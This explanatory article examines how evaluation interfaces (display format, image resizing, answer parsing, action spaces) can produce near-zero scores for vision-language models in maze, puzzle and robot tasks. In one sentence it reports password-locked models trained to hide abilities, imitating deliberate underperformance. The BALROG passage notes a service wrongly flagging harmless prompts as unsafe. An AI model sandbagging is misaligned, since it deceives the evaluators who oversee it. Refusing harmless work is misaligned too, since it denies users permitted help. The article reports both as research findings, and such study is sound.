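# Elicitation gaps in zero-shot evaluation of multimodal models: how an evaluation interface can produce near-zero scores

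## What is an elicitation gap, and how can an interface produce a score near zero?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Researchers test VLMs on charts, photographs, puzzles, games and computer screens, and usually publish one number, the share of tasks that the model completed. Many of these tests are zero-shot, meaning that the evaluators do not train the model on the task or put solved examples in the prompt. The model may still have seen thousands of similar puzzles in its earlier training.

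Every model attempts a task through an evaluation interface, which consists of the prompt, the observations the model receives, the actions it may take, the required output format, and a budget. The budget limits tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), steps, time or money. A program called the harness runs the interface by calling the model, keeping the history, executing the actions and returning the results. Any of these parts can lose correct work, so a capable model can score close to zero. A model that lacks the ability also scores close to zero, even with the best possible interface, and the published score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

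### From task to score

Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, tested three VLMs on mazes shown from above. Each turn has six stages, and a correct result can be lost at any of them.

1. Observation. The harness sends a picture of the maze, which may hold everything the model needs in a form it reads badly. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, asked the model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for the row and column of a marked cell. It answered correctly 23.3% of the time from the plain picture, and 75.4% of the time once they had printed row and column numbers along the border.
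2. Reasoning. The model works out what to do, and its budget may run out first. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave a text model the same school mathematics problems twice. With room for 8 tokens per answer it scored 0.08%, and with room for 1,024 it scored 93.18%.
3. Choice. The model picks an action or an answer from those on offer. If the prompt describes the tools or their syntax wrongly, a sound plan turns into a useless command.
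4. Parsing. A program reads the model's text and looks for the choice in it. Verma scored one frozen set of answers with three plausible extraction rules and got 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. A response that the program cannot read as an allowed answer is an invalid output, and it usually counts as a failure.
5. Execution. The harness carries out the action. Tools break, environments crash, and a session can expire while the model waits in a queue.
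6. Scoring. A second program compares the outcome with the goal. On a multiple-choice test, Verma's scorer looked for the answer letter at a position where the prompt format did not reliably put it. The model scored 21.10%, about what guessing would give, against 75% to 77% through three compatible set-ups.

In a game or a software task this loop runs dozens of times, and an error in the last stage can fail a run in which every other stage succeeded. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 text-only agents through chains of up to 20 requests to business software. In 77% of the failed runs on the longest chains, excluding chains that no model passed, the agent had brought the system to the correct final state and failed only when it handed over the answer. That is a lost capability if the user needed the answer, but not if they only needed the database changed.

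### Defining the gap

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do, short of changing the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, for the British government. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that encourage the model to split a task into parts, tools such as a command line, several candidate responses from which the evaluator keeps the best, and software that leads the model through rounds of revision. The elicitation gap is a subtraction:

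elicitation gap = best score under permitted elicitation − measured score

The size of an elicitation gap depends on which changes the evaluation rules permit. In an early experiment, METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, gave 195 tasks to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The raw pretrained model solved 5% through a basic harness. A released version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30% through a similar harness. Better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose among eight proposed actions at every step, raised the released version's score to 38%. If the rules permit further training, the raw model's gap was at least 33 points. If they hold the released model fixed, the estimated gap is 8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a careless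 choice of harness could also create a gap.

A model's best possible score is unknown because the permitted combinations of prompts, tools, image formats and budgets are practically endless, and an evaluator tries only a few. The best score among those few cannot exceed the best among all, so the difference an experiment finds is a lower bound on the gap. Finding a better interface proves that a gap existed, but failing to find one does not rule a gap out. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) says that evaluators have no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* likewise describes AISI's methods as a long way from the ceiling that a well-motivated user might reach.

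The lower bound may not hold if evaluators try twenty prompts on the same tasks and report the highest score. Part of that score is luck, so the measured gap may exceed the real one. AISI's remedy, which is standard in machine learning, is to tune the interface on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

Most of the term's short history is from the GPT-4 era. In January 2024, Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argued that safety tests often try to find an upper bound on ability, so evaluators need to measure maximal rather than average performance, and a better technique might overturn any negative result. METR used the phrase "elicitation gap" that March. In guidelines of the same date, METR (2024) also separated "spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions, from "real" ones, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea,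 and called its own recommendations reasoned guesses. Apollo's similar term, "evals gap", means a shortage of good evaluations. The two are easy to confuse. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) credits Apollo, METR and AISI with documenting the elicitation gap, but interprets "evals gap" as the difference between what a model can do and what a naive tester sees. An interface that hides ability also differs from a model that deliberately underperforms. *The Elicitation Game* imitates deliberate underperformance with models trained to conceal abilities until they receive a password.

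### How small losses per step reach zero

A 5% loss matters little on a test of single questions, but on a long task it can reduce the success rate to nearly zero. Suppose that an episode has n steps, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that one failure ruins the episode. The whole episode then succeeds with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to show that the success rate falls to a chosen value s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps.

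| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | about 7 steps |

The interface affects p, the probability of success at each step. Suppose a model chooses the right action 99% of the time, but the harness fails to read or execute 5% of those right choices. Success per step drops to 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, and success over 50 steps drops from 61% to under 5%, even though the model's choices are just as good as before. Losses from weak settings can multiply in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine separate settings, each of which retains 90% of a model's performance, together retain 39%, though they add that real settings interact and can compensate for one another.

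Real episodes break the formula's assumptions all the time, mostly in the agent's favour:

- Retries. If the agent notices a failed step and gets one fresh attempt, success per step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, and success over 50 steps from 0.5% to 61%.
- Recoverable errors. A wrong turn in a maze costs a few moves. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The formula suits Sokoban much better than the maze.
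- Partial credit. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 95% of the time completes 8% of episodes but 95% of steps, and a score that counts steps would report the second number.

The assumption that errors are independent also fails. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in computer-use tasks a step was wrong 58.1% of the time after a wrong step and 5.3% of the time after a correct one. Taken at face value, those rates imply that about 6.6% of 50-step runs would contain no errors. For an agent with the same long-run error rate, about 11%, but independent errors, the figure would be 0.3%, because the errors would be spread across more runs.

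Earlier errors probably cause some of that clustering. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's history and saw its later accuracy fall, though models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Some of the clustering also comes from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns about observational studies. If an agent never errs on half its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 95%. The formula then predicts 8% success over 50 steps, but the true figure is about 50%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) similarly objects that curves plotting success against task length cannot show whether risk falls as a task goes on or whether the tasks differ.

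Wan and colleagues tested this prediction. Agents passed 20-part chains 33 percentage points more often than the product of their pass rates on the parts. The researchers' grading accounts for some of this difference, since few parts depended on earlier ones and a typical successful run needed only 14 calls for 20 nominal parts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model and not a confirmed law, which seems about right. Independent compounding explains how a small loss per step can produce a score near zero, but it should not be used to infer a model's accuracy per step from its score.

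### What a score near zero leaves out

All-or-nothing scoring discards most of the information at the bottom of the scale. Under the simple formula, a model that gets 94% of steps right completes about 4.5% of 50-step tasks. On a benchmark of 50 such tasks, it has roughly a one-in-ten chance of completing none, which would give it the same score as a model that acts at random.

Guruprasad and colleagues ran into this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-27B. The three solved 6 of 150 maze episodes between them (4, 1 and 1), through an image-only interface that the researchers had picked although it was the weakest they tried. They therefore also computed progress. A search program finds the smallest number of actions from any position to the goal, counting the keys and doors still to come, and

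progress = 1 − (actions remaining at the end ÷ actions remaining at the start)

The progress measure gives an agent credit for fetching the right key even if it never reaches the goal. Ranking the models by progress reverses their order by mazes solved, and the researchers decline to rank them at all. The logs show how the models failed, which neither measure does. In the last 30 actions of failed episodes, Claude was driving into a wall 91% of the time. Kimi returned to places it had already visited, with revisits rising from 2.7% of its actions early in an episode to 21.2% late. Qwen kept turning in place. These faults need different fixes, but they all appear as zeros in a table of solved mazes.

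You also can't tell from a single score which stage failed. Zhang and colleagues gave five open-weight models Sokoban levels as pictures. When the models had to write the whole solution at once, none solved more than 1.3% of the levels. The researchers then tested smaller skills on the same boards, using both pictures and text. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was misreading the pictures. It correctly predicted the outcome of a single move 81.0% of the time from text but only 50.0% from pictures, and in 78% of its wrong answers from pictures it had also misplaced the player. The other four models stayed near the 20% chance level even from text. Three of them predicted moves correctly 89% to 98% of the time once they were told what the next two cells contained, so they knew the rules but could not apply them to a board. The fourth, MiniCPM-V 4.6, reached only 22.7% even with that help. Its score of zero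 on whole solutions seems to reflect a missing ability, though confirming that would take further tests.

Failures at one stage can also hide failures at another. InternVL3.5-8B, one of the models that struggled with the rules, solved 0.4% of Sokoban levels from pictures and 5.3% from text when it could see the board again every few moves, a gap of about five percentage points. On mazes, where planning is easier, the same model solved 8.9% from pictures and 65.8% from text, a gap of about 57 points. The Sokoban result alone could lead someone to underestimate how much pictures lower this model's score.

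## How does the way a task is shown change the score?

Before their main maze test, Guruprasad and colleagues measured how much the display affected the score. They ran a protocol sweep, which changes one feature of the interface at a time while the models and tasks stay fixed. Their three models solved 27 of 45 episodes when each turn showed a picture of the maze with a written description of its current state. With the picture alone, they solved 5.

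### The mazes and their rules

The environment, MultiNet v2.0-Gridworld, has mazes on grids of 8×8 to 14×14 cells. An agent has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, toggle and done. Some mazes contain only walls. Others add keys and locked doors, switches that open gates, or decoys such as a wrong key or a dead switch. The agent collects a key by standing on it and using the pick-up action. It opens a door by toggling from the next cell while holding the matching key, and flips a switch by toggling while standing on it. In the main test, the prompt gives the model the goal and the six actions but doesn't explain how the objects work, so the model must find out by trying them.

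The progress score depends on the fewest actions the agent still needs to reach the goal. A program called the oracle finds this exact number by breadth-first search. It lists every situation the agent could reach in one action, then in two, and so on until one of them has the agent on the goal. A situation includes the agent's position and direction, what it carries, and which doors and gates are open. An agent that starts 40 actions from the goal and finishes 30 away scores 1 − 30/40, or 0.25. Plain distance would be a worse measure because it would reward an agent for standing beside a goal that is behind a locked door.

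An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, when it has taken three times as many actions as the oracle (the step cap), or when its position, its inventory and the mechanisms have stayed unchanged for 30 steps in a row (the stall rule). Of the 150 episodes in the main test, 139 ended by the stall rule, six at the goal and five at the step cap. Raising the cap would probably have changed little, though allowing more unchanged steps might have let a few more runs succeed.

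### Twelve versions of one test

For the sweep, the researchers used 15 mazes that were not in the main test. Three models attempted each maze under 12 conditions, for a total of 540 episodes, or 45 per condition. In the baseline condition, the prompt gives the task, the actions and the positions of the mechanisms. The model sees the current state as a picture and as text, along with pictures of the three previous states, and chooses one action. The baseline also includes one solved maze as an example, so it isn't strictly zero-shot.

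| Change from the baseline | Solves out of 45 |
|---|---|
| Extended thinking switched on | 30 |
| None (baseline) | 27 |
| Shorter prompt, with only the task and actions | 27 |
| Longer prompt, which explains every mechanism | 25 |
| No solved example | 25 |
| Several steps planned per turn | 20 |
| Text summary in place of the three earlier pictures | 17 |
| Chat history accumulated over three turns | 15 |
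| No history | 14 |
| Compass directions in place of left and right turns | 12 |
| Entire route in one response | 11 |
| No text description of the current state | 5 |

If every episode had an independent 60% chance of success, luck alone would move a count of 27 up or down by about three. The differences between the three prompts and the gain from extended thinking are therefore too small to distinguish from luck. A drop of 22 solves is far too large for luck to explain. The models also did worse without the earlier pictures, and worse the further ahead they had to commit. The order of the conditions was similar for all three models.

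A sweep like this can't show how two changes combine. Prompt wording barely mattered when every picture came with a text description of the maze. Without the description, a prompt that lists where the keys and switches are might matter a great deal, because the model would have no other written source for their locations. A prompt that explains the switches might also matter a great deal, and so might extended thinking. The researchers tested none of these combinations in the sweep.

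### Why the main test used the weakest display

For the main test, the researchers chose the picture without the description, the shortest prompt, and extended thinking with room for 64,000 output tokens per turn. They knew the image-only condition had scored lowest, but they wanted the model to work out what an action did by comparing the pictures before and after it, and many real interfaces also return only a rendered screen. Showing only the picture is a reasonable way to measure how models cope with such interfaces, but a poor way to measure the most a model can do. The researchers say that their near-zero scores describe performance under image-only observation.

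Removing the description lowered the score from 27 of 45 to 5 of 45, a drop of 49 percentage points, on the same mazes with nothing else changed. This isn't a comparison of text with pictures, since the baseline supplied both. The baseline also scored 56 points higher than the main test, where models solved 6 of 150, but that difference doesn't isolate the elicitation gap because the mazes, the prompt, the thinking setting and the form of the history all changed. The baseline's 15 sweep mazes may well have been easier. Of the 50 mazes in the main test, 22 need about 60 actions or more, and no model solved any maze that needed more than 45.

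More reasoning did not make up for the missing description. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a median of 289 tokens per turn, Qwen 3.6-27B wrote 16,444 and Kimi K2.6 wrote 20,184. Qwen and Kimi used roughly 20 and 26 times as many tokens as Claude per new cell reached. They explored more of the maze than Claude, but each solved one maze, while Claude solved four. Kimi's run cost about $265 and Claude's about $44. Claude also allocated its reasoning poorly, writing a median of 234 tokens after a move that changed nothing and 579 after a move that made progress.

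Most agents got stuck far from the goal. The median closest approach was 47.5 actions away, and no failed run came within three. Average progress fell from 0.29 on mazes of up to 30 actions to 0.07 on mazes of more than 60. The share of Qwen's steps that reached a new cell fell from 24.5% to 2.4% over an episode. Claude's collision rate was 91% in its last 30 actions. Because the stall rule stops a run after 30 actions that achieve nothing, this rate shows which useless action Claude repeated, not how often it hit walls in general.

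### What happened at the switches

The researchers call the switch result their strongest finding. Mazes with a switch and gate accounted for 105 of the 150 episodes, and no model solved any of them. In 38 of those episodes, an agent stood on a working switch and could have opened the gate by toggling it once. The models flipped only two switches in the whole test but opened 15 doors.

Guruprasad and colleagues attribute this to the models never discovering what a switch does. A key has the same colour as its door, and keys appear in any model's training data, but a switch is a circle on a tile that nothing in the picture connects with a distant gate. The researchers argue that the models' perception, navigation and execution must have been good enough for switches because the models could handle keys and doors.

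Gates clearly limit agents' progress. In mazes that need 45 actions or fewer, the number of gates and the model together account for about a quarter of the variation in progress, while path length and the model together account for about 1%. This doesn't show why gates are hard, and at least two other explanations fit the logs.

- Misjudged position. The models tried to pick something up 220 times and got 27 keys. The researchers take this as a sign that the models don't track which actions are available, but an agent that believes it is one cell away from where it really is would leave the same record. Such errors are common in other VLMs: Zhang and colleagues found that 75% of the mistakes Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct made in locating a cell were off by exactly one.
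- Misplaced toggles. A door opens from the next cell, but a switch works only from its own. A model that walks up to a switch and toggles it has the right idea and gets no response. The researchers count 115 toggles that changed nothing without saying what the agent was facing each time. They have released the logs, so somebody could check.

The number of toggles is slightly uncertain. The paper reports 132 toggles and 15 door openings twice, once for the 105 switch episodes and once for all 150 episodes. Both counts can't be right, because some of those doors were in solved mazes that had no switch. If 132 is the total for all 150 episodes, the models toggled less than once per episode on average, so they hardly experimented. They flipped only two switches, so they also had almost no chance to compare the pictures before and after a gate opened, which was the inference the image-only display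 was meant to test.

Failure to discover how the switches work is a plausible explanation, but nobody has properly tested it. Two experiments would help. One would keep the pictures and tell the model how a switch works. If it still failed, discovery would not be its main problem. The other would describe the maze only in text. If the model worked out the switches from text but not from pictures, it would have a problem with perception. The researchers plan a text version, and they concede that part of the failure may be perceptual and that one unfamiliar mechanism is weak evidence. It would also help to know whether any of the 27 baseline solves involved switches, because the baseline prompt did not explain them either.

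### Text against pictures in other tests

Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, compared pictures with text on 100 other mazes, which had no switches. The model received each maze as either a picture or the correct text grid, and had to give the entire shortest path in one response. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 mazes from pictures and 90 from text. With reasoning on in both runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 2 from pictures and 80 from text. The headline result for Sonnet is a rise from 6 to 80, but the 6 comes from a run with reasoning off.

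The models' written reasoning shows how the pictures led to errors. The models copied the maze into a text grid and then searched that grid in words, one path at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 copied an 8×8 maze as 10×10, so it searched the wrong maze. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes from pictures, so only some models had this difficulty. Opus 4.8, the version in the MultiNet test, is a close successor of Opus 4.7. That makes it more likely that Claude, at least, was misreading the MultiNet pictures, though its ability to read images may have improved between versions.

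Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison with seven models on their own mazes, showing the models the board again every few moves. The table combines some of their results with Rodríguez Salgado's. The mazes and rules differ between the two studies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Study | Solved from pictures | Solved from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rodríguez Salgado | 2% | 80% |
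| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rodríguez Salgado | 31% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Zhang and colleagues | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 32.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | Zhang and colleagues | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Zhang and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The two newest frontier models did not score measurably lower when they were shown the tasks as pictures. Both score so close to perfect on mazes that a small drop might not show, but on Sokoban, which they do not always solve, the difference was also within the margin of error. An evaluator who compares one of them with a small open-weight model using only pictures is partly measuring how well the small model reads grids.

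Showing a task as text instead of pictures doesn't always raise the score, and Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct did better with pictures. *VisGym* (2026) redrew four of its puzzles in text characters. Every model did substantially worse on one of them, an equation made of matchsticks, probably because the characters distorted the digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one of the other three and barely changed on the remaining two. The open-weight models struggled with all four puzzles in both forms.

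The best-known earlier evidence comes from *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tested the models of the time on six games, comparing text alone with text plus a picture. Adding pictures lowered GPT-4o's average progress from 32.3% to 22.6% and Llama 3.2 90B's from 27.3% to 21.0%, but raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.6% to 35.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 21.0% to 25.8%. The averages don't cover the same games, though, because one of the six, TextWorld, has no pictures. Gemini had scored zero on TextWorld after Google's service flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. If the games count equally, leaving TextWorld out raises Gemini's text score to about 25.2%, and nearly all of its apparent gain from pictures disappears.

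BALROG (Paglieri et al.) and the MultiNet sweep (Guruprasad et al.) measured different things, though both are often cited as showing that models do worse with pictures. BALROG added a picture to a description that was already sufficient, and some models did worse as a result. The MultiNet sweep removed the description, so the models had to rely on the picture.

The display also affects how well models learn. *Gym-V* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and found that adding a caption to the picture helped in all four environments tested. On a longest-path task, the agent with captions soon came close to the best possible score, while the agent without them made little progress.

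### When the text does part of the work

A text description can give a model more information than it would get from the image itself. Sankar and Xu (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, studied this with 1,328 multiple-choice questions about photographs from a campus robot, such as how many objects of one kind were in view or how far away the nearest was. In their system, called semantic serialization, object detectors find the objects and estimate their distance and direction, and an ordinary program writes the results as text. A language model then answers the question from this text without seeing the photograph.

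With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the text route answered 78.9% of questions correctly, compared with 74.6% for a VLM of the same size that saw the photograph. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 76.7% and 69.1%. The text route had an advantage because Sankar and Xu had trained its detectors on photographs from the same collection, while the VLM had no such training. When they trained both language models on the same questions, the routes tied at about 84%, so the small VLM could learn to get the information from pixels, although it did not do so zero-shot.

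Most of the advantage came from what the program computed in advance. It sorted each object into the same distance bands as the answer options, such as "under 5 m". When Sankar and Xu gave plain distances in metres instead, 71% of the advantage disappeared at the smaller size and 83% at the larger. A bare list of objects made the results 14 points worse.

The definition of elicitation excludes changing the task, and replacing a picture with text may change it. With a written description, the model no longer needs to see what the picture shows. If the description also sorts distances into the categories used in the answer, it removes some of the reasoning too, so a high score is weaker evidence that the model can solve the original problem. Evaluators who replace pictures with text should publish the text so that readers can judge how much of the task is left for the model.

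Sankar and Xu report that the benefit of the text route shrinks in newer VLMs. In the next generation of models, the text route scored 6.0 points higher at 4 billion parameters and 2.3 points higher at 8 billion, though the second difference was within the margin of error. This is weak evidence of a trend because the newer models were also slightly larger and the margins of error overlap. But GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored no lower when shown pictures, which also suggests that the benefit is shrinking.

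### When resizing removes the answer

A picture can also lose the relevant detail before the model receives it. Most services that host VLMs limit the size of an image and shrink anything larger. The size at which a detail arrives is simple to calculate:

received size = original size × (received image width ÷ original image width)

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. Anthropic's service shrinks the photograph to about 2,200 pixels across, so the car is about 6 pixels wide in the image Claude receives. If asked the car's colour, Claude may fail even if it has no trouble recognising colours.

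To measure the effect, Vohra and Xu printed random five-character codes on plain backgrounds of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels tall on a background 1,024 pixels wide, but needed capitals 12.0 pixels tall to do as well on a background 8,000 pixels wide. They then asked several models 601 questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles raised the accuracy of the Claude and Gemini models by 11 to 14.5 points.

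Undoing the shrinking accounted for only part of that gain. Tiles raised Sonnet's score by 17.2 points on photographs that the service would have shrunk, but also by 5.3 points on photographs it would have delivered at full size. Vohra and Xu believe a small object is easier to recognise when it fills more of the image.

OpenAI's service also produced near-zero scores, because at its default setting it rejects very large images instead of shrinking them, and Vohra and Xu counted each rejected photograph as a wrong answer. The service rejected 144 of the 150 photographs in one of their question sets, so GPT-6.1 Sol could not have scored above 4% on that set, regardless of its visual ability. The model scored 50.7% over all 601 questions, but 79.0% on the photographs that the service accepted. With tiles, which avoid the rejections, its overall score was 83.7%.

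Shrinking the images alone can also bring a score close to zero. *MM-OptBench* (2026), a test in which models formulate optimisation problems from text and images, reran 780 problems at five image sizes with the same prompts and scoring. Three models averaged 16.1% at full size and 15.6% with the width and height reduced to 60% of the original. The average fell to 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%, presumably because labels and numbers became unreadable. An evaluator who tried only the smallest size would have concluded that these models can hardly do the task.

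Sending the largest possible image can produce a lower score than sending a smaller one. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) enlarged images without adding detail, and several models improved at 1.5 times the original size, then got worse at larger sizes. They also placed images on larger white backgrounds. Long, thin backgrounds lowered accuracy by 5% to 18%, more than backgrounds that grew in both directions, even though the thin ones produced fewer tokens. Schild and de Melo suspect that unusual proportions disrupt how models track position in an image.

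Resizing probably doesn't explain the maze results. Rodríguez Salgado's pictures were 1,024 pixels square, small enough that Anthropic's service didn't resize them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still described an empty 5×5 maze as 6×6. The cells in that maze were very large, so the problem was in counting them. Row and column numbers along the border, which had already helped Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking locate cells, raised the share of Zhang and colleagues' mazes it solved in a single response from 13.8% to 38.7%. It solved 48.9% when the mazes were given as text. Frontier models sometimes need the same help. On mazes drawn in flat colours without grid lines, GPT-6.1 gave the right row and column for a marked cell only 43.3% of the time, and the printed numbers raised that to 88.8%.

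## How does the choice of available actions change the score?

A model can understand a task, see it clearly and still fail because it has no usable way to act. Robot control is good evidence of this, since evaluators can connect the same model to a robot in several ways. In *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave language models from several companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, a simulated robot arm and kitchen chores such as putting a plate on a stove. The models had to write each movement as seven numbers. The best completed 5.5% of its attempts, and many completed none. In *Show-Harness*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead let Gemini 3.1 Pro choose from nine commands, such as left, down and grasp, and it completed 89 of 100 attempts to put objects on plates and in bowls.

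The tasks, robots and prompts also differed, so the action space (the set of actions a model may choose from) doesn't account for the whole difference.

### Four ways to control a robot

| Interface | What the model writes | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values | Motor forces, or numbers for how far the hand moves and turns | Carries out exactly that motion |
| Generated code | A program that calls vision and movement functions | Finds objects, calculates joint angles, runs the program |
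| Named skills | The name of a whole action, or an instruction to a trained robot controller | Performs the entire movement |
| Small directional steps | One command, such as "move left" | Moves the hand a fixed short distance |

In Berman and colleagues' test, three of the seven numbers set the hand's movement, three set its rotation and one set the gripper. After each movement the model received camera images and force readings, but not the objects' coordinates. Newer models got further than older ones before failing, but still grasped the object relatively rarely. Part of the difficulty was judging where things were. The researchers added a cursor that the model could place on the gripper camera's image to learn what was there and how far away it was. With the cursor, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%, although it still had to write the same seven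 numbers.

For a version with named skills, Berman and colleagues added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. MolmoAct proposed each motion, and the language model accepted, edited or replaced it. Every language model did far better this way than when it wrote the numbers itself, but worse than MolmoAct did on its own, so most of the improvement came from MolmoAct. The language model contributed something on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, where Mythos Preview completed a substantial share.

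Changing the interface can also change which model looks best. In a pinball-like game that no model had seen before, GPT-5.4 was the only one that consistently trained a competent controller by reinforcement learning, although it played relatively poorly through the other interfaces. Some failures remained under every interface. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, whether it set the motor forces itself, wrote a controller in Python or trained one. Setting the forces directly failed even though Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the models chose them. Real-time control would have needed about 83 commands a second, and the models produced fewer than one.

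### When functions do more of the work

When a model acts by writing code, the evaluator decides how much each available function does. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. Some conditions provided functions that each replaced many lines of code, while others provided only basic functions, such as one that finds an object in an image and another that calculates joint angles. Average success rose steadily as the functions did more, and program crashes explained only part of the difference.

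Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the same functions and reached 88.5%, which no model matched in a single attempt. The comparison favours the humans because they debugged their programs until they worked. Still, their score shows that the functions were sufficient for the tasks, which low model scores alone could not have shown.

Feedback made up for having only low-level functions when Gemini 3 Pro could run a program, read a description of what had changed in the scene, and write a new program. With the low-level functions and this feedback, it did better than in one attempt with the high-level functions, and about as well as with the high-level functions and the same feedback. Raw camera images were less useful as feedback, and on average the models did worse with them than with the program's printed output alone.

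Training helped a small model too. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B stacked cubes in 4% of attempts, which rose to 44% after reinforcement learning with the functions. The human-written programs succeeded in 73%. The small model's near-zero score was therefore largely due to a lack of training in using these functions, though it would have stayed at 4% under rules that forbid training.

More powerful functions don't always produce better results. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a small test by the data company Toloka, Toropov (2026) connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot and kept the low-level controller fixed. The robot had to pick up a named object and put it in the correct container. Astra succeeded in 90% of 20 scenes when it chose movements from the camera images, but in only 30% when it used a program it had written in advance. The program failed on objects with unusual shapes, such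 as clamps, because it could handle only cases that somebody had anticipated.

Astra scored lowest when it chose predefined movements from text descriptions, at 25% on an easier test where the program scored 60%. That version also removed the images, so the result can't be attributed to the predefined movements alone. Twenty scenes is a small sample, but the difference between 90% and 30% on the same scenes is too large to be chance.

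### Knowing the goal without knowing the direction

In *ActionEQA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs understand the actions they choose from in robot interfaces. They collected 8,795 multiple-choice questions from recordings of real robots and gave them to 34 VLMs from 2025 or earlier. Some questions show the scene before and after a movement and ask what the robot did. Others give the first picture and the action and ask for the resulting picture. The action may appear as a goal ("close the microwave"), as directions along the robot's axes ("move along positive X direction"), or as seven numbers.

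Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, scoring 58.4% overall against 95.6% for humans. It identified the goal in 70% to 78% of questions when shown the pictures before and after, depending on the source of the recordings. It identified the directions in only 43% to 44%, where guessing would get about 25%. For example, it could often recognise that the robot had put a lemon on a plate but not work out which way the hand had moved.

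Oddly, it picked the correct seven numbers 71% to 74% of the time, probably because the wrong answers were copies of the right one with a sign reversed or two values swapped. A model could therefore pick the option that the others resembled. Claude Opus 4's results fit this explanation. It chose the right numbers 72% to 74% of the time but scored 30% to 36% when it had to predict the resulting picture from the numbers.

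Bao and colleagues conclude that models are weakest at the middle level, the direction words, mainly because of rotations. The directions also follow axes that a photograph doesn't show. Replacing numbers with words may therefore help little unless the model can relate the words to the image.

### How Show-Harness works

Show-Harness, released in September 2026, defines its directions relative to the camera views. An attempt goes through these steps:

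1. The VLM divides the instruction into stages, such as grasp, lift, move, place and release. Each stage has a condition that the model can check in the images.
2. On each turn, the model receives a view of the workspace and a close-up from the robot's wrist. It also receives text with the gripper's height and state and the five most recent actions.
3. The model chooses one of nine commands, which Chen and colleagues call semantic units: forward, back, left, right, up, down, grasp, release or done.
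4. A fixed program called the interpreter turns a directional command into a new target for the hand:

   new position = old position + step length × direction

Each step is 2 cm when the target is visible from the wrist and 4 cm otherwise. The interpreter blocks any movement that would leave the permitted workspace or hit the table, then calculates the motor commands for the robot being used. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the model chooses another action. An attempt fails if it reaches 50 steps.

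When the target is far away, the model may choose several moves at once. The interpreter does not use vision or make decisions about the task, so the same command from the same position always has the same effect.

The prompt also includes instructions to find the largest gap between gripper and target and reduce it, never to reverse the last move, and to lift the gripper and realign it after it closes on nothing. An engineer wrote this procedure in advance, so the model's 89% depends partly on a human's knowledge of how to grasp things.

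### What the 89% is compared with

Chen and colleagues tested eight systems on ten tasks, in which a real robot moved a block, a banana, a tennis ball, a teddy bear or a chess piece to a plate or a bowl. Each system made ten attempts per task.

| System | How it controls the robot | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Show-Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | Directional steps | 89% |
| Show-Harness with Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | Directional steps | 86% |
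| RATS | Generated code | 57% |
| Harness VLA | An agent supervises a VLA | 50% |
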